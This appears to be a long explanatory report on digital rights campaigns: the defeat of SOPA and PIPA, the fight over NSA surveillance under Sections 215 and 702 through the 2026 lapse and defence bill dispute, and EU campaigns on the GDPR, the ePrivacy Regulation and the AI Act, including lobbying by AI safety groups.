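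The response in Congress is easier to check, because ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, was tracking members' public statements. ProPublica's *SOPA Opera Update* gives the tally for both chambers on either side of the protest:

| Position on the bills | Start of 18 January | Early 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | 0 | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

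No member of Congress came out in favour that day, but more than 60% still had no known position, and those leaning no objected only to the bills as written. In the Senate, Fight for the Future counted at least 36 opponents, up from five at the start of the year, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *SOPA blackout was biggest online protest in history, backers say* (2012). Wyden would have needed 41 to win the procedural vote scheduled for 24 January. On 20 January the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, postponed the vote, and SOPA's sponsor, Lamar Smith, did the same in the House.

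### Did Google win it?

Lobbying on the bills was probably close to even, and campaign contributions heavily favoured the entertainment industry. Some observers still thought that one rich industry had simply beaten another. Mitchell (2012), in *The secret behind the SOPA defeat*, quotes Lee Drutman of the Sunlight Foundation, which tracks money in politics, calling the "David and Goliath" version mostly a myth. Google spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first three quarters of 2011, against the Motion Picture Association's $1.3 million, but those totals cover every issue and leave out the association's allies. CNNMoney's *SOPA and PIPA attract huge lobbying on both sides* (2012) put Comcast, which supported the bills, at over $5 million and Google at about $4 million, while warning that such figures are very rough.

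Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013) give the rival account in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*. They collected 9,757 online stories about the bills published from September 2010 to January 2012. They started with a database of news sites and blogs and followed links until they found nothing new. They mapped who linked to whom, month by month and later week by week, treating a link as a sign that a writer thought the source worth citing.

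Techdirt received the most incoming links in the debate over the bills, with 337, followed by EFF with 315. The New York Times had 78 and Google 64. For over a year the discussion involved a small set of technology sites, advocacy groups and bloggers, and about a third of all the stories appeared in the week of the blackout. Larger sites repeatedly drew attention to obscure work. Sanchez's article on the $58 billion figure got few direct links, but Techdirt and EFF pointed readers to it, and Reddit users then shared the Techdirt story. By the time Google and Wikipedia joined in, the early critics had turned an argument about piracy and jobs into one about censorship.

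Benkler and colleagues acknowledge that their map of links missed private emails and meetings, as well as Facebook and Twitter, so it can't show what lobbyists told senators. Benkler had also argued for years that the internet gives ordinary citizens this kind of influence, so the finding supported what he already believed. The timing is better evidence for their view. Google lobbied throughout 2011, but the bills had only 31 declared opponents on the morning of the blackout, compared with 101 a day later.

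Mitchell accepts that public anger was the immediate cause. Drutman explains in CNNMoney's *Millions in SOPA lobbying bucks gone to waste* (2012) that when the public cares about an issue, "the money matters less". Companies did help to make the public care. Google put a petition on its home page, which few campaigns could arrange. Companies also gave members of Congress a business reason to change sides, particularly after the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, dropped its support for SOPA in November. But the centrepiece of the day was the blackout of Wikipedia, a site run by a nonprofit, whose volunteers had debated the action in public.

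### How left and right worked together

The partnership started in 2010, when Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who helped to start Demand Progress, emailed Patrick Ruffini, who built online campaigns for conservative causes. Swartz suggested working together against Leahy's first bill. According to Free Press' *The SOPA/PIPA Fights Should Serve as a Warning to Trump* (2017), Ruffini replied that he was already working on it and hoped to offer "a friendly spot for people on the right". He set up a separate group, Don't Censor the Net, with its own petition. Ruffini kept working with David Segal and David Moon of Demand Progress until the end of the campaign, but neither side had to ask its supporters to join the other's organisation.

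The coalition's members opposed the bills for different reasons. Progressives disliked giving Hollywood a way to shut down speech, and libertarians and Tea Party activists disliked giving the federal government power over the internet. Venture capitalists worried about start-ups, engineers about the domain name system, and large websites about the cost of policing their users. They could all describe the bills as censorship. Segal maintained that the two political camps had not compromised, because they agreed on policy on many of these issues. An alliance like this was easier to form over copyright than it would have been over most subjects, since neither party had a settled position on it. Conservatives were divided, and National Review ran an article by Smith defending his bill.

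The coalition also never had to agree on a replacement bill. Wyden and Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman, introduced one, the OPEN Act, which would have sent complaints about foreign sites to the International Trade Commission. The commission's orders could have cut off payments and advertising but would not have affected search results or domain names. The OPEN Act didn't become law either.

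### What lasted

Neither bill has passed since, so the victory met the five-year test, but the idea behind them has survived. The day after the blackout, the Justice Department seized Megaupload, a file-sharing service that SOPA's supporters had used as their main example, and New Zealand police arrested its founder. The government evidently had more power over foreign sites than its allies had admitted. Masnick adds that site blocking has gradually entered laws around the world, and that some people who fought SOPA now support parts of it.

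He also says that the coalition "easily fractured soon after", yet Techdirt's *Winding Down Our Latest Greenhouse Panel*, from the same anniversary series, credits the fight with "longstanding new alliances". Both descriptions are accurate if the first refers to the millions who signed petitions, most of whom did not stay involved, and the second to the organisers, who stayed in touch. EFF, Demand Progress, Free Press, Mozilla and Fight for the Future quickly built a joint site against NSA surveillance in June 2013, and in 2017 dozens of groups marked the blackout's fifth anniversary with a promise to keep defending the internet.

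Sifry (2022) asks in *Jan 18, 2012* why nobody turned the people who protested against SOPA and PIPA into a standing movement. Fight for the Future tried to do this in 2012 by setting up the Internet Defense League, a network of websites that would display a protest message whenever the organisers sent an alert. Wilson told Sifry that this proved difficult because later threats seldom resembled SOPA, so the organisers had to explain each one from scratch and find new partners. Cheng said that they had tried something like local internet rights clubs but had not concentrated on it. Organising in person takes volunteers a great deal of time, and Wilson doubted that the group could have used that time well.

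The nearest thing to a successor was the campaign for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. About four million people commented when the Federal Communications Commission considered the question in 2014, and the commission adopted strong rules the next year. In 2017, when a new majority planned to repeal the rules, the commission received over 22 million comments. Nearly 80% were fake, many of them from a campaign that the broadband industry had paid for. The remaining four to five million were about as many as in 2014, so this public, though smaller than the one that opposed SOPA and PIPA, seems to have held steady. The commission still repealed the rules that December, less than three years after adopting them.

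Sifry's other interviewees blame the subject more than the organising. Ethan Zuckerman, an academic who studies online activism, thinks it is easier to campaign against a bill than against companies whose products people use every day. He admits he still uses Google's search engine because it is better. Wilson found it much harder to rally people around privacy than against SOPA, even after the Snowden disclosures, because people felt they could do little about it. He concedes that Google had some influence over the many advocacy groups it funded, but thinks government surveillance got more attention mainly because it was the more serious threat.

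Cory Doctorow, a novelist who has long worked with EFF, blames market concentration. He argues that technology firms had to care what their users thought in 2012 because users could easily leave. The Go Daddy boycott supports this, since customers moved some 80,000 domain names within days. His claim that the industry was bad at lobbying is less convincing, because Google was already spending heavily on it. But his account explains why the alliance with companies was hard to repeat. When campaigners fought the EU's Copyright Directive, with what Doctorow calls the largest petition in EU history, they faced opposition from the big technology firms as well as the entertainment industry. The directive became law in 2019.

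## NSA surveillance law from the Snowden disclosures to 2026

Opponents defeated the copyright bills in sixteen months, but the fight over the National Security Agency's (NSA) surveillance began in June 2013 and has not finished. It drew in many of the same organisers, who started from a worse position because the NSA was already collecting the data, while SOPA and PIPA were only proposals. Campaigners who want to stop an existing programme ordinarily have to get a new law through Congress. The expiry dates Congress had put on both of the laws in question, Section 215 of the Patriot Act and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), helped them.

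### How the two programmes worked

On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published a secret court order that Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, had given to reporters. It required a division of Verizon to send the agency daily records of all its customers' calls. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The order came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Section 215 let the FBI ask that court for records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Since 2006 the government had argued that everyone's phone records were relevant, because analysts could not know in advance which ones would matter, and the court had agreed.

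The NSA kept the records for five years. An analyst would start from a number with a suspected link to terrorism and look up every number in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers, and then their contacts. If everyone has 40 contacts and no two people share any, three steps from a single number reach 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 people, or about 66,000.

Section 702 dates from 2008 and covers the content of messages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) and ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, it works like this:

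1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write certifications, each naming a category of intelligence they want, such as counterterrorism or (since 2025) drug trafficking. The surveillance court reviews them for up to a year at a time, along with the agencies' rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching the data. It does not approve individual targets.
2. The NSA picks targets by phone number or email address. Each target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad, and the NSA must record its reasons in writing.
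3. The government directs American phone and internet companies to hand over the target's communications.
4. The messages go into databases. The NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center each search their own holdings.

The database includes Americans' messages because foreign targets write to Americans. If a target in Lahore emails a cousin in Ohio, the government also gets the cousin's replies, which officials call incidental collection. An FBI agent can then search the database for the cousin's name or email address without a warrant, which critics call a backdoor search.

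### Phone records and the USA FREEDOM Act

In July 2013, weeks after the first disclosures, Justin Amash, a Republican, and John Conyers, a Democrat, proposed cutting off funds for the bulk collection of phone records. The House rejected their amendment by only 217 votes to 205. That October, Patrick Leahy introduced the USA FREEDOM Act in the Senate. Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Patriot Act, sponsored it in the House.

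The case for keeping the programme was weak on its merits. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no terrorist threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

The coalition broke up over how the bill defined the terms the government could use to demand records. The version that the House Judiciary Committee approved in May 2014 required a "specific selection term" that uniquely described a person, entity or account. After talks with the administration, House leaders loosened this to a "discrete term, such as" one identifying a person, address or device. Critics feared that such an open-ended phrase could cover a whole city. EFF, the Open Technology Institute and Access withdrew their support, as did an alliance of companies that included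 Google, Apple and Microsoft. The ACLU disliked the changes but still thought the bill was a step forward. The House passed it by 303 votes to 121. Many of the groups supported the bill again after Leahy wrote a tighter version for the Senate, but in November that version fell two votes short of the sixty it needed.

On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled, in a case the ACLU had brought, that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, but did not decide whether the collection was constitutional. The ruling divided the groups again, because they had now won in court part of what a new version of the USA FREEDOM Act offered in exchange for renewing Section 215. EFF withdrew its support and asked for a stronger bill. Demand Progress and Fight for the Future wanted Section 215 to expire. CDT and the Open Technology Institute backed the bill.

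Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June. The Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to renew it unchanged, but on 23 May the Senate rejected both the House's bill and a two-month extension. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, then blocked attempts to speed up the Senate's work, and Section 215 lapsed. On 2 June the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act 67 to 32, and President Obama signed it that night.

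The groups that had backed the bill were probably right not to rely on the ruling. Four weeks later the surveillance court held that the New York decision did not bind it, and allowed the NSA to continue collecting during the six-month transition that Congress had granted. Leaving Section 215 expired would also have ended the programme, but only if Congress had not later revived it. The groups that refused to compromise still helped the negotiators, because the threat to let Section 215 expire was credible only if someone was willing to carry it out.

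Under the new law the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could ask only for those within two steps of a particular number. The act also brought in independent lawyers to argue before the surveillance court and required the government to publish important rulings and annual statistics. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records after finding that companies had sent data the agency had no right to, and it soon stopped using the system. Section 215 expired again in March 2020, and Congress has not renewed it. The reform therefore passed the five-year test. An older and narrower power to demand business records remains in force, and ODNI counted 268,369 unique identifiers in data from such orders in 2025, up from 63,260 the year before.

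The USA FREEDOM Act did not stop warrantless searches under Section 702 or change the NSA's overseas collection under a 1981 executive order. The Snowden disclosures had a wider legal effect in Europe, where they helped advocates of stronger data protection law.

### The votes on a warrant

Most proposals for a warrant would let an FBI agent check whether an American had been in contact with a target, but would require a judge's approval before the agent read the messages, with exceptions for emergencies. The House has voted on some form of this five times:

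| Date | Proposal | For–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | No money for searches without a warrant | 293–123 | Dropped from the final spending bill |
| June 2015 | The same | 255–174 | Dropped from the final spending bill |
| June 2016 | The same | 198–222 | Failed |
| January 2018 | Warrant rule, in a broader reform amendment | 183–233 | Failed |
| April 2024 | Warrant rule, in the renewal bill | 212–212 | Failed on a tie |

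The two large majorities are weaker evidence than they look because members could vote for a spending limit knowing that negotiators would probably remove it later. The 2016 vote came four days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando.

Congress extended the deadline for renewing Section 702 from 31 December 2017 to 19 January 2018. Defense Daily reported that Justice Department and intelligence officials insisted there was "no substitute for Section 702". The law Congress passed that month renewed the programme for six years and required the FBI to get a court order before reading results in one narrow type of criminal case. Year after year, the government reported that it had obtained no such orders.

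By the next deadline, at the end of 2023, the critics had stronger evidence. The FBI had searched for information about people who took part in the 2020 racial justice protests and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, and about 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The House Judiciary Committee approved a warrant requirement by 35 votes to 2. EPIC (2023) and more than thirty other groups asked congressional leaders not to attach an extension to the annual defence bill. The leaders did so anyway, which moved the deadline to April 2024.

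That month Donald Trump, then a candidate, told Republicans on social media to "KILL FISA", and nineteen of them joined the Democrats to block House debate on a five-year renewal. Leaders got the bill to the floor by shortening the renewal to two years. The warrant amendment then failed in a tie. Speakers by custom seldom vote, but Mike Johnson voted against the amendment, which would have passed if he had abstained.

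The resulting law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, barred the FBI in most cases from searching the data solely for evidence of a crime, and turned the bureau's internal approval rules into legal requirements. It also widened the range of businesses the government can compel to help. A coalition letter published by Free Press describes this expansion as a response to a surveillance court ruling about a type of business that the government still hasn't named. Supporters of a warrant requirement lost, but they brought the next deadline forward by three years.

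### The dispute over the FBI's searches

The intelligence agencies argue that the 2024 law solved the problem. The numbers come from ODNI's reports and the agencies' one-page summary, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026):

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI searches for Americans' data | 119,383 | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Foreign targets (estimate) | 246,073 | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |

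The FBI's figure for 2021 was 2,964,643, according to The Record. Much of the fall since then came from a change to the FBI's software, which used to include Section 702 data in searches by default and now requires agents to opt in. The figure rose by 34% in 2025, which ODNI describes as a slight increase, while the number of targets rose by 20%. The other three agencies also searched the data, using 7,724 terms about Americans in 2025.

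Officials make a serious case for the programme. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the government attributes more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing to Section 702. According to the agencies' summary, the programme contributed to 53% of the FBI's technical reporting on China and 77% on Russia, and the FBI receives data on only about 3% of targets. Searching the data can help identify the victims of a cyberattack or clear someone who shares a name with a terrorist, and it gathers no new data. The surveillance court also sometimes refuses the government. In February 2025 it rejected the first application to use Section 702 against drug traffickers, and it gave approval in April only after the agencies had tightened their rules. The main gap in the officials' case is that these percentages don't show how much of the reporting depends on searching for Americans without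 a warrant, which is the only part of the programme that the warrant proposals would change.

Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* disputes the reported numbers. In August 2024 the Justice Department learned that FBI agents had been using a filter that listed everyone in contact with a foreign target and let agents pick out a person and read their messages. The FBI did not treat this as searching, so it did not count these searches or require a lawyer's approval for them. The department took several months to decide whether this counted as searching, and the FBI switched the filter off only in early 2025. The search totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore minimums. The summary's 98.9% compliance figure likewise excludes searches that the FBI had not identified as searches.

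The legal dispute is over whether the government needs separate justification to search data it already holds. Officials say it doesn't, because they collected the messages lawfully. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that each search must be judged separately under the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, and the trial court in that case later found the government's warrantless searches unconstitutional. No ruling has settled the question nationally.

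Critics also cite the drop in FBI searches as a reason to require warrants. When the FBI was running more than 200,000 searches a year, officials could say that warrants would overwhelm the courts. In 2025, only 28% of its searches returned anything. If agents had needed a warrant only when a search found something, the FBI would have had to request at most about 2,100 that year, by its own count. Courts could manage that number, although judges would refuse some applications because agents often search early, before they have probable cause.

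### The alliance between left and right

The campaign for a warrant has lasted longer than any other single-demand coalition in this history. Its left and right wings write mostly to their own sides. In March 2026, according to Free Press' *Massive Coalition Calls on Democratic Leadership to Stand Firm* (2026), Free Press Action and Demand Progress organised 90 groups to press Democratic leaders to resist the White House. A month later Americans for Prosperity, which the industrialists Charles and David Koch founded to promote small government, made its own appeal to members of Congress. Its *Letter of Support* (2026) describes Section 702 as a dragnet that caught the messages of almost every American. The two wings also sign joint letters to the leaders of both parties. Demand Progress had much the same arrangement with Patrick Ruffini's conservatives over SOPA.

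The campaign has lasted partly because its demand, "get a warrant", is easy to explain, comes from the Constitution, and does not require supporters to agree on how large the government should be. The deadlines matter at least as much. Section 702 comes up for renewal every few years, so the groups can reuse their arguments, allies and letters, whereas the threats that followed SOPA seldom resembled it. The coalition can also survive the loss of a partner. FreedomWorks, a conservative group that had opposed attaching renewal to the defence bill, closed in 2024, and others on the right carried on.

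The organisations have been more consistent than the politicians. In April 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 128 of the 212 votes for a warrant came from Republicans. By 2026 Trump was president again, and the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes his post saying that the military "desperately needs" the law. Some legislators, such as Ron Wyden, have held the same view throughout, but many favour a warrant more when the other party runs the FBI. This sustains the campaign, because one party is always out of power, but it also makes a majority hard to assemble. After more than a decade, the alliance has not got a general warrant requirement into law.

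The coalition's list of demands has grown. EPIC (2026) lists four that it put to Congress on 1 June: a court order for searches about Americans, a narrower definition of the businesses that must help with surveillance, a stronger role for independent lawyers before the surveillance court, and an end to the data broker loophole. Data brokers are companies that buy and resell personal information, including location histories from phone apps. Since 2018, police have needed a warrant to get months of location history from a phone company, but agencies can buy similar data from a broker without one. The NSA has confirmed that it buys records of Americans' internet use. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop such purchases, but the Senate never took up the bill. The letter from Free Press cites a poll in which 80% of Americans wanted the government to get a warrant before buying such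 data. A letter published by the Consumer Federation of America adds that AI can combine this data into a detailed profile of a person, a concern that also came up in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### The lapse of June 2026

The two-year renewal of Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. The House leadership wanted to renew the law without changes, but a bipartisan group of members insisted on a warrant requirement. Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*, an EFF article, describes an overnight standoff that ended with a ten-day extension. That month, 42 House Democrats broke with their party to vote for a three-year renewal with no privacy amendments, but it did not become law. A 45-day extension followed. EPIC's *702 Bipartisan Coalition Letter* (2026) blames the deadlock on congressional leaders, who refused to allow floor votes on reforms after allowing them in every earlier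 renewal. On 10 June EFF argued that Congress should add a warrant requirement or let the law expire, as Guariglia (2026) explains in *The 702 Ultimatum*. The House failed to pass another extension on 11 June, and Section 702 expired at the end of the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called it the first meaningful lapse since Congress created the law. In 2024 the Senate had narrowly missed its midnight deadline, but the law lapsed only briefly before President Biden signed the renewal.

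The privacy groups cannot claim all the credit. Trump had appointed Bill Pulte, a housing regulator whom Democrats regarded as a loyalist, as acting Director of National Intelligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *Can the US Block Terror Plots With Lapsed Spy Power* (2026), Democrats were blocking any extension because of him. On the day of the House vote, EPIC (2026) and more than ninety other groups were still writing to 42 Democrats to ask them to change their minds, which suggests that the argument for a warrant had not won those members over by itself. But because of the sunset, the groups did not need to persuade everyone for the same reason, and members with other grievances could help to stop a renewal.

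Collection continued after the law lapsed, because Congress had provided that any order, authorisation or directive then in force would last until its own expiry date, and the surveillance court had approved a new certification in March. The court has not published the order. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news summary of 4 December, reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that supports a warrant requirement, calculates that the order runs until 17 March 2027. In the meantime, companies must still comply. They remain protected from lawsuits, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. The court similarly ruled in 2008 that directives under an earlier, expired law still bound a company. The Brennan Center therefore thinks a company that stopped cooperating would risk heavy fines without any benefit.

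The transition rule makes the sunset a much softer deadline than it appears. Legislators could let the law lapse in June without being blamed for a sudden loss of intelligence, which made it easier to hold out for reform. For the same reason, the government was under little pressure to make concessions over the summer.

### The defence bill

Democrats won both houses in the November elections and would take control in January, so supporters of Section 702 decided to get it renewed first by attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the Republican senator Mike Rounds had described this plan openly. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and its likely next chair, argued for acting before January because otherwise Congress would pass "a very different 702". Sledge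 (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that privacy advocates accused Himes and Mark Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, of ignoring what midterm voters had asked for. The intelligence director, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress that delay would endanger lives.

Himes's remark is about the best evidence that sunsets give critics leverage. He supports the programme and has no reason to exaggerate its opponents' strength, yet he expected them to win real changes if Congress had to start from an expired law. If Section 702 were permanent, the new majority would have to pass a reform and find a president willing to sign it. As things stand, it can decline to bring back the old version.

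On 12 November EFF and more than 25 other groups sent a joint letter opposing the plan. They called adding the renewal in the final negotiations, without proper debate and a vote, "a serious procedural and substantive failure", and again demanded a court order before searches and an end to the data broker loophole. They also object to must-pass bills for a practical reason, which is that a member can vote against Section 702 alone at little political risk, but voting against the defence bill means voting against military pay. The same request in the 2023 letter had failed. Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, warned on 20 November that a stopgap budget bill could also be used to pass the renewal.

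On 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and the question was still open in the summary of 4 December. If Congress passes nothing before the certification runs out, the Congressional Research Service expects the government to fall back on the older parts of FISA. It would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and it could not get orders for anything like 349,823 people. In June, the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Intelligence and Judiciary committees, urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The president could sign such an order without a vote in Congress, and the critics would lose the advantage that the sunset had given them.

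## Three European laws: the GDPR, the ePrivacy Regulation and the AI Act

EU laws seldom have an expiry date that critics can wait for, as American critics of Section 702 could. Since 2012, European groups have spent much of their effort trying to get laws passed. Only the European Commission can propose an EU law. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where national governments sit, each adopt their own version. Negotiators then settle a common text behind closed doors in meetings called trilogues. The law passes only if Parliament and the Council agree.

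EDRi coordinated much the same network of groups in campaigns on all three laws, against many of the same companies. The network got a strong data protection law, no regulation on the confidentiality of communications, and an AI law with large exceptions to the ban the network wanted most.

| Law | Proposed | Parliament's position (for–against–abstaining) | Council's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
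| GDPR | January 2012 | 621–10–22, March 2014 | June 2015 | Adopted April 2016 |
| ePrivacy Regulation | January 2017 | 318–280–20, October 2017 | February 2021 | Withdrawn 2025 |
| AI Act | April 2021 | 499–28–93, June 2023 | December 2022 | Adopted May 2024 |

### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, for everything it does with such data. People can ask to see the data an organisation holds on them and, in many cases, have it deleted. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that each country had written into national law in its own way. The new rules were stricter, but companies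 had only one set to follow.

Members of Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. Early in 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who had filed complaints against Facebook, noticed that some of them matched lobbyists' papers word for word. German journalists and programmers then built a website, LobbyPlag, that showed amendments next to documents from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and others. Privacy groups also send members draft amendments, so copying isn't a scandal in itself, but LobbyPlag gave newspapers in each country a story about their own representatives. Louis Michel, a former Belgian foreign minister, blamed an assistant after LobbyPlag counted more than 150 of his amendments that would have weakened privacy.

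The Snowden disclosures came while the GDPR was being negotiated. Before publishing its proposal, the Commission had dropped a clause limiting when companies could hand Europeans' data to foreign authorities, after lobbying from Washington. In October 2013 Parliament's civil liberties committee restored a version of the clause, and a weaker one survived into the final law. Governments reacted less strongly. EU leaders met that month, a day after reports that the NSA had tapped Angela Merkel's phone, and still let the target for adoption slip to 2015 at Britain's urging.

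Business never united against the GDPR, and political scientists explain this differently. Nikhil Kalyanpur and Abraham Newman (2019) point to the alliance between American and European companies. The Americans gained influence through their European partners while few people were paying attention, but the alliance became a burden after Snowden, when the public associated American technology firms with the NSA. Ece Özlem Atikcan and Adam Chalmers (2019) examined which firms lobbied on which side and found that a company's sector mattered most. Finance and retail companies tended to oppose the law, but a larger, more varied group with more lobbying power was on the other side. Moritz Laurer and Timo Seidl (2021) put more weight on Europe's existing data protection law and on a few determined policymakers, for whom Snowden's leaks created an opportunity.

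If Atikcan and Chalmers are right, the privacy groups faced less corporate power than they believed, which makes their win less impressive. All three studies also cover only the GDPR, so it is hard to tell how much the win depended on Snowden's 2013 disclosures. The ePrivacy Regulation is the closest comparison, because the same groups asked for similar protections soon afterwards without the help of such a disclosure.

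The GDPR easily passed the five-year test on paper, but enforcement has been slow. Ireland's regulator takes the lead on many of the big American technology firms because their European headquarters are there. In 2017 Schrems founded noyb to file complaints under a GDPR clause that lets nonprofits act for individuals. A dispute he began in 2013 ended in a €1.2 billion fine for Meta in 2023.

### The ePrivacy Regulation

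The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications, and its 2009 amendment is the reason websites ask permission before they place cookies. When the Commission proposed a regulation to replace it, the directive's confidentiality rules covered telephone companies but not services such as WhatsApp and Skype. The regulation would have extended the rules to those services. It would also have restricted the use of metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where) and required browsers to let people refuse third-party tracking in one setting instead of on every site. Parliament wanted to go further by making browsers block such tracking by default and forbidding sites to shut out anyone who declined it.

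Publishers and advertisers argued that the browser setting would destroy the income that paid for free news. Telephone companies wanted to make money from metadata, as their internet rivals did. Parliament approved its position by only 38 votes, and the proposal then spent more than three years in the Council. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down the data retention directive in 2014, and several governments wanted the regulation to leave room for national laws requiring companies to keep communications records. The Council's eventual position left out the browser setting. Trilogues began in 2021 but failed to produce a deal. In 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposal, saying that it foresaw no agreement and that newer laws had made the text outdated.

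The ePrivacy Regulation's delay in the Council is usually attributed to low public attention. That is probably right, but a scandal alone would not have been enough to end the delay. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The public was furious, yet the Council did not speed up. The GDPR was about to take effect, so politicians could present it as the answer, and few people outside Brussels knew that the ePrivacy Regulation was stuck. The Council is also harder to shame than Parliament. LobbyPlag, a website that traced amendments to lobbyists' proposals, worked because Parliament publishes amendments under their sponsors' names, whereas governments negotiate in Council working groups that publish little.

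Companies also lost nothing by waiting for the ePrivacy Regulation, because they had already adapted to the directive it would have replaced. With the GDPR, delay meant continuing to deal with 28 different national laws, which many companies wanted to end.

### Facial recognition in the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and requires safeguards such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems in areas like hiring, education and policing. It requires little of most other systems. The digital rights groups' priority was face recognition in public places, which compares everyone who passes a camera with a list of wanted people. The Commission's draft banned live use by the police but allowed several exceptions.

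EDRi and its allies had launched a campaign against such surveillance, Reclaim Your Face, in 2020. The next year they opened a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition that the Commission must answer if it gets a million signatures, but it fell far short. The campaign still gave Parliament a simple demand to adopt. In October 2021 Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on automated recognition in public. In June 2023 it wrote a full ban on live recognition into its version of the AI Act, after rejecting conservative amendments that would have restored exceptions for the police.

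The groups then tried to hold Parliament to its vote. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* (2023) urged its two lead negotiators that October to keep the rules on policing, migration and national security. By EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), written on 8 December as the last talks dragged on, the UN's human rights chief and the EU's data protection authorities were backing Parliament's bans. According to Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023), 70 groups and 34 experts signed it. That night the negotiators reached a deal that lets the police use live face recognition in public to:

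- search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Under the AI Act, police can use live biometric identification in public only if their country has passed a law allowing it and a judge or independent authority approves each use. In urgent cases they may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. Using biometric identification to search recorded footage is not banned but counts as high-risk.

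The Act also excludes any AI system used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs it. Governments argued that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. But the Court of Justice had held in 2020 that EU privacy law still applies when a state orders telephone companies to keep data for national security. According to Statewatch, more than 60 organisations unsuccessfully asked legislators to bring such systems under the Act.

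CIVICUS says 150 groups were in the coalition behind the AI Act campaign, and considers the law's exceptions for defence, law enforcement and migration major loopholes. In Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the groups said they took a "much more critical stance" than the institutions celebrating the law. They won some bans, including one on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. But the Council represented governments whose police wanted the technology, so the groups were asking those governments to restrain themselves, whereas most of the GDPR's costs had fallen on companies.

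### AI safety groups and general-purpose models

AI safety advocates also lobbied on the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, opened a Brussels office in mid-2021. The institute's *AMA* lists its European team's priorities as reducing existential risk from AI and regulating autonomous weapons. In its work on the AI Act, the institute focused mainly on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which were hard to fit into a law that sorted systems by their intended use. An adviser to a conservative member of Parliament called the three-person team "rather pragmatic", according to a news.am summary of a Politico report. Others worried that the institute drew attention away from more pressing harms.

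AI ethics researchers and AI safety advocates both wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, though for different reasons. According to MediaWell, Timnit Gebru, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and others released a brief in April 2023 arguing that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and must not be exempt. Over 50 people and organisations signed it. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute (2023) told negotiators that the largest companies should not escape their duties by declaring their systems unsuitable for high-risk uses. The institute cited fundamental rights as well as safety, and asked for a new AI Office that would consult civil society.

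Opposition to binding rules on general-purpose models was strong. In late 2022 the Council extended some high-risk rules to general-purpose systems but left the details for the Commission to settle later (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Byte by byte*, 2023). A year later France, Germany and Italy argued that companies should regulate themselves. Cédric O, a former French minister lobbying for the AI company Mistral, had an outsized influence on France's position, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Experts replied with an open letter to the three governments (Euronews, 2023). The campaign network Avaaz ran a petition defending both human rights protections and binding rules on general-purpose models.

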